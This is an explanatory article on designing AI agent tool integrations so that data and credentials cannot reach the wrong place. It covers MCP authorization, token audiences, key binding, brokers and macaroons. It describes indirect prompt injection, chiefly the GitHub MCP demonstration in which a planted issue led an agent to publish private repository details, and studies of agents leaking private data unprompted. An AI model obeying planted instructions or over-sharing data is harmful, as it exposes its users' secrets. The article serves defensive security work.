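# Preventing misrouted data and credentials in AI agent tool integrations by design

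## How agents send data and credentials to the wrong place

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling software tools to carry out a task. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as one that reads mail, queries a database or posts a message. Most useful tasks need several tools. An agent that answers customers' mail has to read the mail, look up the customer's account and send a reply, so it needs credentials for both the mail service and the database. Private records therefore pass through the same program that writes to strangers, and the credentials for both services are kept nearby. Sometimes a record or credential ends up somewhere that nobody authorised. The usual safeguards are permissions, written policies and a person who approves each step. Some security researchers are instead trying to build interfaces between agents and tools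 that make it impossible to connect them in ways that send data or credentials to the wrong place.

### The loop, the servers and the keys

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop. The application that runs the agent sends the model the user's request and a description of every available tool and its parameters. The model returns text, which is either an answer for the user or a request, in a fixed format, to call a tool with specific arguments. The model executes nothing itself. The application parses the request and either runs the call or declines to. It then appends the tool's result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

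A check can go between the model's request and the action. However, on every pass the application turns the conversation into one long string containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched, including web pages and emails from strangers. Markers show which part came from whom, but nothing forces the model to treat fetched text only as data. This makes prompt injection possible: someone places an instruction in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it instead of the user's instructions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

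This is indirect injection, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from direct injection, where the attacker can add text to the user's own input. An indirect attacker needs only a page or document that the agent will eventually fetch, and no contact with the agent itself.

Kim and colleagues also divide tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something, such as by writing a file or sending an email. This is close to the distinction between a source, where data enters the agent's work, and a sink, a tool call or channel through which data leaves it. The two divisions don't match exactly, so counting only the tools designed to send data would miss some sinks. A web search retrieves information, but it also sends the search terms to someone else's server, so an agent that searches for a customer's name and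 diagnosis has sent them out. A link to an outside host can also send data out when the user's screen loads it.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the directory for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, lists over 950 MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, typically for one service, such as a calendar, file store or code-hosting site. The application on the user's side, called the host, opens a separate client for each server. The client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and schema. The schema formally specifies the arguments the tool takes and their types. The model chooses a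 tool from the list, and the client sends the call to the server.

In the Model Context Protocol's architecture, the full conversation history stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another. This keeps a calendar server from looking into the mail server, but results from all the servers still enter one conversation, and the model can copy any of them into the arguments of its next call. An ordinary schema doesn't prevent this, because it might require only that a message body be a string, and a string containing somebody's salary meets that requirement.

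A credential is a secret, such as a key or access token, that lets its holder act on a service. The Model Context Protocol has an optional authorization mechanism. Under its rules, a server running on the user's machine takes its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and files around the program. A remote server should receive access tokens through OAuth, a web standard that lets a user grant an application access without giving it a password.

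Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, reports that an agent on a developer's machine inherits whatever keys and tokens are available there, and that most of them are bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, from any computer. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan also cites a survey of public code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were still valid. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports that an automated analysis of the source code of 10,655 MCP servers found exposed bearer tokens, API keys that the code passed onward, and login details in plain text. These are ordinary programming faults that can occur even when the model behaves correctly.

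### Three different failures

Agents can send data and credentials to the wrong place in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may not prevent another. People tend to call all of them "leaks."

An agent can send a valid credential to the wrong service. For example, it might include its payroll system token in a request to a calendar server. If the payroll system accepts the token from anyone who holds it, the calendar server's operator can then use it to access payroll. The MCP authorization rules address this case by requiring clients to state which server they want a token for and requiring servers to refuse tokens meant for another server.

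An agent can also deliver private data to the wrong recipient without misplacing any credentials. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. The example comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Judging a disclosure therefore requires knowing where the data is going, not just whether it is on a list of secrets.

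In the remaining failure, an agent uses its own access rights on an outsider's behalf. The outsider never has direct access to private files, but gets the agent to fetch them. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The outsider can get the files even if the agent only ever sends its credential to the service that issued it.

### A public issue and a private repository

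The standard example is *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. Developers use the GitHub site to keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, which is a bug report or comment, on a public repository. Everyone can read a public repository's pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code.

Invariant Labs set up a user with one public repository, a Pacman game, and several private ones. The user ran Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application, with the GitHub MCP server connected to their account. An attacker then filed an issue on the Pacman repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces part of the issue's text, which praises the project and says it is a pity that the author is not better known. To fix this, it proposes reading the README file (the introductory page)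 of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* quotes a further line saying that the author doesn't care about privacy.

The user later asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. When the agent reached the planted issue, it read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the Pacman project. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

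Now take the same events and look only at permissions.

| Step | What happened | Why the permissions allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outsider filed an issue on the public repository | Anyone on GitHub may do so |
| 2 | The agent read the public repository's issues | The user asked it to |
| 3 | The agent read the private repositories | It acted with the user's own account |
| 4 | The agent opened a pull request on the public repository | The user may write there |
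| 5 | The outsider read the pull request | It was public |

No step breaks a rule. Access control checks each read or write request separately, and all five of its decisions were correct. The harm comes from following step 3 with step 4, a combination that no permission covers. Invariant Labs therefore argued that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch on its side. The tools were also trustworthy, unlike in earlier attacks that depended on a tampered tool.

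Ganesan instead blames a single broad token that covered every repository the user could reach. With a token for the Pacman repository alone, step 3 would have failed, and so would the attack. But a narrow token works by denying the agent any access to the private repositories. A user who wants help with a public project and a private one in the same session has to grant access to both, which makes the attack possible again. Invariant Labs similarly complained that token permissions are often too rigid for agents, though it was also selling an alternative.

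Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops the Pacman attack, but a coding assistant is much less useful if it can't access private code, read bug reports, or submit changes.

Using a better model may not prevent the attack. The agent in the demonstration ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model with extensive safety training, and Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors also missed the attack. Models have improved a good deal since May 2025, and a current one might well resist the same issue text, but that would not show that it resists other texts an attacker could write.

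### The same leak without an attacker

Costa and colleagues point out that language models misread their users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, with consequences that can look much like those of a malicious instruction. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later article on the same line of work, turns this into a rule of thumb for designers: whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or because an attacker prompted it.

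In the article's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written to Alex. The agent reads both messages and drafts replies, and it may include the figures in its reply to Marco. Marco hasn't attacked anything, and the agent is allowed both to read Priya's email and to answer Marco's.

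*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in mock versions of applications such as email, documents and calendars. The agents could finish every task without the protected details. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the candidate's background-check record to the hiring manager. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. Giving the agents five attempts at each task instead of one raised these shares by 4 to 19 percentage points. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card numbers and 84.7% of personal preferences.

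Leakage was far from zero in all of these tests, but the rates don't predict how often agents would leak in an ordinary office. Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions to invite over-sharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and used language models to judge which disclosures were improper. *Capable but Careless* (2026), in which 12 of 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, explicitly warns readers to treat its rates as a ranking of agents, because its scenarios are harder than normal traffic. The same study found mitigations that lowered leakage by 33 to 36 points without retraining any model, and the agents also became more useful. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test built on company workflows, agents generally leaked less to external parties than to colleagues, and more to superiors than to subordinates. A filter on mail leaving the company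 would therefore miss most of these leaks.

None of these cases involves malicious instructions, so a defence that searches for them would detect nothing. A limit on which destinations can receive data from a given source applies whether an attacker or a mistake caused the call.

### Where to stop a bad connection

There are roughly four places to put such a limit, and the Pacman case can serve to tell them apart.

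The earliest place to stop this is the interface. If the session has no tool that can reach the private repositories, or if the agent's credential doesn't work there, the agent can't access them, whatever instructions the planted issue contains. Ganesan's proposal applies this idea to credentials. Each agent gets a separate key for each service, held in secure hardware and useless at any other service. The program that launched the agent fills in the service's address, so the model can't choose it. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. Such a key also wouldn't separate two repositories at the same service, so Ganesan's design adds narrower permissions to do that.

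If the model first writes out its intended steps as a program, a checker can examine them before anything runs. The checker rejects the whole program if any part of it would send text from a private source to a public destination.

Alternatively, the application can check each call before executing it. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that compares each GitHub call with the earlier ones in the session and blocks it if it names a different repository. This rule would have stopped the agent at step 3 of the demonstration, but it would also stop a developer who wants to carry a fix from one project to another. Microsoft's version is more selective. It labels data with, among other things, who may read it, and compares the labels with the call's recipients. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both Priya's and Marco's mail, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

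The remaining safeguards rely on a person or a model to follow a rule. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance on tools, a human should always be able to refuse a call, and applications should show the user a tool's inputs before the call is made, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Claude Desktop asked for confirmation by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass adds that a confirmation prompt protects only those who check every detail of the action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes calls all day. An instruction never to reveal private code likewise relies on the model to follow it, and the rest of the conversation also influences what the model does.

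The first two of these are structural restrictions, which are limits built into an interface so that a forbidden connection either cannot be expressed or does not work. Human approval and instructions to the model are procedural controls, which depend on someone or something applying a rule correctly. The check at the moment of the call also counts as procedural here, because it depends on correct labels and policies. If someone has marked a private repository as public, the check will let the contents through every time. It is still much more reliable than a tired user approving calls, because software enforces it and injected text cannot override it.

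The distinction isn't absolute, since someone also has to decide which repositories a token covers, and can decide badly. The difference is mostly that they make this decision once, before the agent has read any untrusted text, whereas an approval has to be right on every call.

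## Access tokens that only one service accepts

The agent in the Pacman demonstration had the confused deputy problem, which programmers knew about long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there, and the billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the billing records.

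The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, and couldn't specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a customer who can't write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

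### A tool server as the deputy

An MCP server is in much the same position as the compiler. It often holds valuable credentials of its own, such as a database password, and it acts on requests from other programs.

Suppose a company runs a calendar server and a database server, and both accept any unexpired token from the company's sign-in service. Alex's agent obtains a token only to look up meetings, and has to send it to the calendar server to do so. An intruder who has taken over the calendar server can copy that token and present it to the database server, which then uses its own password to fetch Alex's records for the intruder.

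Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this audience confusion and argues that it happens by default when nobody restricts where a token works. OAuth's remedy is to give each token an audience, the service that should accept it.

### How a token gets its audience

OAuth separates the authorization server, which issues tokens, from the service that accepts them. *RFC 8707* added a parameter, `resource`, that lets a client tell the authorization server which service it is requesting access to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to send this parameter. When a client uses an MCP server for the first time, the sequence is as follows.

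1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it with status code 401 and points to a document listing the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The client reads the document, picks an authorization server and fetches that server's description of its addresses and features. It records the authorization server's identifier for later.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the client's ID, the permissions it wants (called scopes), and the MCP server's address in the `resource` parameter. It also includes a hash of a random secret, which the client keeps to itself.
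4. The user signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code, and it should include its own identifier.
5. The client compares this identifier with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the authorization server the code, the random secret and the `resource` parameter again.
6. The authorization server checks the secret against the hash and issues an access token whose audience is the MCP server.
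7. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks the audience each time and returns another 401 if the token is for a different service.

The random secret, part of a technique called PKCE, stops someone who intercepts the one-time code from exchanging it for a token. The comparison in step 5 prevents a different theft, the mix-up attack, which *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016) identified during an attempt to prove OAuth secure. When a client uses several authorization servers, an attacker who controls one of them can trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The credential is then misrouted at an earlier stage, before the code is exchanged for a token. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the revision of 28 July 2026 made the comparison compulsory for clients whenever the identifier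 is present. It also forbids clients to reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.

The language model takes no part in this sequence. As long as the application keeps the sequence in its own code, an instruction planted in an email cannot change a token's audience.

### A calendar token in the wrong place and in the wrong hands

An access token is often a signed list of named fields. The one that Alex's client gets for the calendar server might look like this, with plain names where a real token would have full web addresses:

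```
iss    company sign-in service     (who issued it)
sub    Alex                        (whose authority it carries)
aud    calendar server             (where it works)
scope  events:read                 (what it allows)
exp    15:00 today                 (when it expires)
```

If the intruder presents this token to the database server at 14:30, the server rejects it because `aud` names the calendar server, even though the signature is genuine and the token hasn't expired. Controlling the calendar server no longer gives the intruder access to the database.

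A thief who copies the same token from a log file on Alex's computer can use it to read Alex's calendar until 15:00. The calendar server accepts any copy of a bearer token if its signature, audience, scope and expiry time are valid.

To stop the thief, using the token must also require something that isn't in the log file. The client generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the authorization server, which puts a fingerprint of it in the token. With each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement of what it is requesting and when. The calendar server checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. The OAuth standard for this is called DPoP. Another OAuth standard, mutual TLS, ties the token to the certificate the client uses for its encrypted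 connection. *Resilient Risk based Adaptive Authentication and Authorization (RAD-AA) Framework* (2022) requires both an audience and a restriction on the sender, to prevent attackers from replaying requests.

| Who presents the calendar token | To which server | Bearer token | Key-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's client | Calendar | Accepted | Accepted |
| An intruder with a copy | Database | Rejected, wrong audience | Rejected, wrong audience |
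| A thief with a copy | Calendar | Accepted | Rejected, no key |
| Alex's client, following a planted instruction | Calendar | Accepted | Accepted |

The last row shows a limit of key-bound tokens. *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (2019) found a related attack on a version of OAuth designed for banking. An attacker who controlled a misconfigured address gave an access token to an honest client, which presented it to the honest service. The attacker gained read and write access through the client despite the checks on who possessed which key. Prompt injection achieves a similar effect more easily, since the attacker only has to get the agent to make the request and the client will sign it.

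MCP's core rules don't include key binding. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lists a standard for bearer tokens but none for binding a token to a key. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients and servers to store tokens securely and recommends that access tokens expire quickly. Quick expiry gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, but an automated attacker may not need long.

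### Why a server may not forward a token

Suppose Alex's agent asks the calendar server to schedule a meeting, and the server needs to reserve a room through a separate booking service. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids the server from forwarding the token that Alex's client sent, even though that is the easiest way to program this. The server also must not accept or pass on a token meant for another recipient.

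The token names the calendar server as its audience, so forwarding it would work only if the booking service ignored the audience. Every other server that receives one of Alex's tokens could then make bookings with it too, and the booking service would be a confused deputy for all of them. Dissanayaka notes that each server in the chain becomes a point from which someone can replay the token. The booking service also couldn't tell from the token whether Alex's client or the calendar server had sent the request.

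Each hop therefore needs its own token. Under MCP's rules, the calendar server acts as an OAuth client itself and gets a token from the booking service's authorization server. The rules don't specify how, but one option is token exchange, defined in a separate OAuth standard, RFC 8693. The calendar server identifies itself to the authorization server, submits Alex's token to show whom it is working for, and names the booking service as the target. The authorization server then issues a new token if its policy permits the exchange.

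| Field | Token sent to the calendar server | Token sent to the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (on whose behalf) | Alex | Alex |
| `aud` (where it works) | Calendar server | Booking service |
| `scope` (what it allows) | Create events | Reserve rooms |
| `act` (who is acting) | Absent | Calendar server |

The booking service can now see that the request is for Alex and came from the calendar server. Someone who steals the second token can reserve rooms but can't read the calendar.

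Token exchange needs an authorization server that recognises the first token and can issue tokens for the second service. This is easier to arrange within one company than between two. For an outside service, an MCP server usually sends the user through a second round of OAuth instead. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a server for Notion, a note-taking service, that first authorises the user's client and then gets its own Notion token. Of the 119 MCP servers they tested in depth, 81 did something similar.

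Separate tokens alone don't prevent the confused deputy problem, because the server in the middle stores other people's authorisation and can still use it for the wrong caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes servers that let one user authorise them and then use that authorisation for whoever calls next. An attacker can exploit this just by calling the tool, without stealing anything. The paper attributes the flaw to the servers' developers rather than the specification, but it also notes that MCP has no rule for tying stored authorisation to a particular caller.

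*MCP-38* (2026) describes a subtler version that can arise when an MCP server uses one fixed client ID at an outside service for all its users. After Alex approves that ID once, the outside service leaves a cookie in Alex's browser to avoid asking again. An attacker can then register their own client with the MCP server and send Alex a link. If Alex opens it, the outside service recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the resulting authorisation code can go to the attacker. MCP's rules require such a server to get Alex's consent for each newly registered client before contacting the outside service.

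### What the rules leave to others

The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). Its audience rules require clients to send the `resource` parameter even to an authorization server that doesn't support it.

However, authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that accepts requests from anyone still conforms. The audience also depends on the authorization server, which is often a product that a company bought years ago for other purposes. *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that the `resource` parameter binds tokens only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". An authorization server without that capability may ignore the parameter and issue a token that works at several services. A strict MCP server would have to reject such a token unless it could establish in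 some other way that the token was meant for it. The agent then can't use the tool, which gives the administrator a reason to turn the check off.

The client may not notice any of this. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server state in its reply which service the token is valid for, so that the client can confirm it. The proposal is a draft, and MCP doesn't require it.

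The defence against mix-up attacks has a similar gap. Authorization servers are recommended, but not required, to send their identifier. If a server neither sends it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without comparing identifiers. MCP's maintainers expect to require the identifier in a later revision.

### How many servers comply

Nobody seems to have measured how many MCP servers check a token's audience, although the protocol has required this check since June 2025. Existing studies mostly count how many servers use OAuth at all, and their counts disagree.

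Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30% used OAuth. Only the OAuth servers could have been following the audience rule. Most of the open servers the team sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

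Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a much worse figure from July 2026, when 91.8% of 414 audited servers had no OAuth. Some of those may have used another kind of login. Padilla was also testing what an outsider without credentials could do, which probably favoured open servers. By contrast, Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 63 of 76 reachable servers required a login, in a small sample that the study dates to June 2025. Most of them were on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform that puts an OAuth login in front of every server it hosts. On Smithery, 53 of 56 servers required a login and none was open, while 7 of the 20 hosted elsewhere were open. Sohail cautions that careful developers may prefer Smithery. Still, a platform's default may well put logins on more servers than a rule that each developer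 has to implement.

Servers can also use OAuth incorrectly. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw, and on 114 of them anyone could anonymously register a client that had login codes sent to any address. An attacker who tricks a user into approving such a client gets a real token with the correct audience, so the server accepts it. On 81 servers, the testers could omit or weaken PKCE. These proportions probably don't hold for all MCP servers. The team could only test servers that allowed automatic registration, which is where the most common flaw occurs, and had to exclude 316 with strict corporate access controls. The July revision has since deprecated automatic registration in favour of a client ID that points to a published description of the client, but the old method still works.

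Zhou and colleagues looked for nine kinds of flaw, but failure to check a token's audience was not one of them. This failure is awkward to test for from outside, because the tester needs a valid token that the same authorization server issued for another service. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists both servers that forwarded tokens without verifying them and a project in which a mismatched field made the server reject legitimate requests. Users complain about rejected requests, so that kind of mistake gets noticed and fixed.

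### What the audience does not restrict

Even full compliance couldn't have kept the public and private repositories apart in the Pacman case, because a token's audience names a whole service. The agent's token carried the authority, while the model supplied the repository name separately, as an argument. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, since its permission came from one source and the file name from another.

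Scopes can narrow a token further, but in MCP they tend to widen as the agent works. When a request needs a permission that the token lacks, the server names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, to keep its existing access. The user may have to approve this, but Dissanayaka points out that the procedure was designed for people clicking through a website. He adds that OAuth can confirm that a grant is valid without showing that the agent should have requested it. Credentials give finer control if the agent can use them only through an intermediary, or if a holder can narrow them before passing them on.

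None of these restrictions apply to the content of a request. Suppose Alex's agent has one token for the database server and another for the calendar server, both key-bound and with the right audience and scope. The agent reads a customer's record with the first token. It then uses the second to create a calendar event, with the record pasted into the description and a guest from another company invited. The token is valid, so the calendar server sends the guest the invitation with the record in it.

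## Credentials an agent can use but not read

Binding a token to a key stops a thief only if the thief can't also copy the key. An agent on a developer's machine often inherits the keys kept there, for example in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. Suppose the agent writes a script that reads `NOTION_API_KEY` and uses the key to fetch a page from Notion. One more line could print the key into the agent's conversation, and the model could then copy it into an email. Both versions of the script read the variable the same way, so the operating system can't allow one and block the other.

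Agent skills, bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent a new ability, make this worse. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer, where the scripts can read environment variables and cloud login files and use the network. Researchers who study capabilities call this ambient authority, meaning that a program gets all the rights of the process it runs in, whether or not its task needs them. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, mentions an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any account on the machine could read.

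Anthropic had a similar problem with its own hosted agents, because code that Claude wrote originally ran in the same container, or isolated environment, as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the container rather than issue narrower ones, which would have required guessing what Claude couldn't do with a limited token. Such guesses go out of date as models improve. OpenAI likewise warns developers that a secrets manager doesn't protect a key if the application then copies the key into the agent's environment.

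### A reference that carries its own authority

An agent needs to make certain calls with a key, but it doesn't need the key itself. *Caging the Agents* describes a design in which the agent sends requests to a local address, where a separate program adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse that address, within limits on destination, size and frequency, but can't take the key from the agent to use later.

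Such a handle resembles the capabilities that Hardy recommended after the compiler accident at Tymshare. In an object-capability system, a program can act on a resource only through such a reference, so knowing the resource's name isn't enough. A program may start with some references, and it gets one to anything it creates. It has to receive any others from a current holder.

Most services use access control lists instead. A code-hosting site keeps a list, for each repository, of the accounts that may read or change it. The agent sends the repository's name, and the site checks whether the agent's account is on the list. The site can't tell who chose the name, and it could have been anyone, including the stranger who planted the issue in the Pacman case. In a capability system, the stranger could still name a private repository in the issue, but an agent without a reference to that repository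 couldn't use the name to access it.

Capabilities don't help as much if the agent holds references to both the public and the private repositories, because text in the issue can specify which one to use. They also make it harder to see who has access and to revoke it. An owner can read an access control list and delete a name from it, but a capability may have been passed on many times. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, whose token design is discussed below, call revocation a long-standing challenge for systems of this type. The usual remedies include credentials that expire very quickly and lists of cancelled credentials that the service checks.

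### A broker that makes the call

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, apply the idea to agents with a credential broker, a separate program that stores the keys and makes authenticated calls on the agent's behalf. The agent reaches it through an adapter that looks like an ordinary set of MCP tools. To send a message to an outside language model, for example, the agent first requests a capability with roughly these contents:

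```
secret   OPENAI_API_KEY              (the key's name, not the key)
method   POST
host     api.example.com
path     /v1/chat/completions
body     must match the schema ChatCompletionRequest.v1
```

The whole exchange goes as follows.

1. The agent opens a session with the broker. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so the agent can't pose as another program.
2. The agent requests the capability above.
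3. The broker checks the request against its policy, which can grant it, refuse it or demand further approval. If the policy grants it, the broker returns a handle that expires and works only in this session.
4. The agent sends the handle with the body of its message. It adds a sequence number, a one-time value and the time, so that nobody can replay a copy of the request.
5. The broker checks the handle, then the method, host, path, size and headers. It rejects any authorization header that the agent has supplied, and it compares the body with the schema.
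6. If everything passes, the broker adds the real key and makes the call itself. It removes any credentials it finds in the response and returns the rest.
7. The broker adds an entry to a log whose entries form a cryptographic chain, which exposes later tampering.

The agent proposes the host in step 2, and a planted instruction can make it propose a bad one. Only the policy prevents the broker from issuing a capability for that host. After step 3, the agent can't change the host. The broker therefore works much like an access control list when it issues a handle, and like a capability system only afterwards.

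Jin and colleagues set stricter rules for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. Developers often use a helper program that holds their private SSH keys and signs login requests for other programs. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker runs coding agents in closed environments called sandboxes, where processes can ask the helper for signatures but can't read the keys. Jin and colleagues reject this arrangement in CapSeal because an agent that can request any signature still has broad authority. CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself, and only if the command fits an approved template and the remote machine proves its identity with a key fixed in the capability. Workflows that depend on the helper therefore have to change.

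CapSeal is a prototype. Its paper reports initial results, although the abstract and conclusion refer to an evaluation plan. In the HTTP tests, prompts that asked for the API key exposed it in every trial with both baseline systems and in none with CapSeal. The design almost guarantees this result, since CapSeal never gives the agent the key. In the SSH tests, no system leaked a key. No system, including the baselines, made an unauthorised call in any test, so the tests can't show whether CapSeal prevents misuse. The confidence intervals suggest about 100 trials per result. The trials were scripted and ran on local machines, and the paper barely describes the baselines. No one seems to have tested CapSeal independently.

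The results for legitimate requests are more informative. CapSeal completed all of them and added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP call and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model's next reply.

### Narrowing a token before passing it on

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which usually need less access than the agent that started them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for an intermediary to give someone limited access to a service. The intermediary can relay the requests, as a broker does. It can ask the service for a narrower credential, which is close to the token exchange described earlier. Or it can make a narrower credential itself, without contacting the service.

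Macaroons are tokens that allow the last of these. They use HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can practically work back from the code to the key. The service starts with a secret root key K and a public identifier, and computes the first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To add a restriction c, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

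new signature = HMAC(previous signature, c)

The holder then passes on the identifier, all the restrictions so far and the new signature, but not the previous signature.

Suppose the code-hosting site in the Pacman case issued macaroons. The user's application holds a macaroon with signature s₀ that covers all of the user's repositories. Three delegations follow.

| Who receives the token | Restriction added | New signature |
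|---|---|---|
| Main agent | c₁: repository is `pacman` or `payroll` | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) |
| Sub-agent for the public project | c₂: repository is `pacman` | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) |
| Second sub-agent, which summarises issues | c₃: operation is `read` | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) |

The second sub-agent presents the identifier, c₁, c₂, c₃ and s₃. The site has K, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with s₃. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

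If the second sub-agent reads the planted issue and tries to open `payroll`, the request fails c₂. Adding a restriction that the repository must be `payroll` doesn't help, since all the restrictions must hold. Deleting c₂ doesn't help either, because the token would then need the signature HMAC(s₁, c₃). The sub-agent can't compute that without s₁, which it never received and can't recover from s₃.

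A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that the user is logged in or that an abuse-detection service has approved the request. Ganesan's proposal for agents has a similar purpose. It combines a limited mandate that a person signs in advance with approval of individual actions.

Macaroons are still bearer credentials, so a thief who copies one can use it within its restrictions. They work only at a service that issues them and understands their restrictions, and only that service can verify them. In the example, the main agent must keep s₁ where its sub-agents can't read it, which is difficult if they all run in the same environment. The second sub-agent also sends its summary back up the chain. If the summary repeats the planted instruction, the main agent may follow it using a token that does cover `payroll`.

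### Placeholders on a deployed platform

Anthropic now keeps credentials out of the sandbox in Managed Agents, its service for hosting other companies' agents. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes the feature, which is in public beta. A developer stores a key, such as one for Notion, in a vault, along with the name of an environment variable and the hosts that may receive the key. Inside the sandbox, the variable contains only a placeholder. A command-line program puts the placeholder into its request as if it were the key. As the request leaves the sandbox, Anthropic's system checks the destination and, if the host is on the list, replaces the placeholder with the real key. Requests to any other host carry only the placeholder, which is useless to the recipient.

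The agent calls MCP servers through a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call. Even the program that runs the agent loop never gets the credential. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then puts the token in the local Git settings so that the agent can push and pull changes. *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the agent never handles this token, but doesn't explain what stops code in the sandbox from reading it.

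The vault puts fewer limits than CapSeal on what the agent can do with a key. The agent's software writes the whole request, and the developer can restrict the hosts but not the paths on them. The Notion key's permissions therefore determine which pages the agent can read or change. In a session with several agents, every agent can use the vault's credentials, so delegating a task doesn't narrow access the way a macaroon would.

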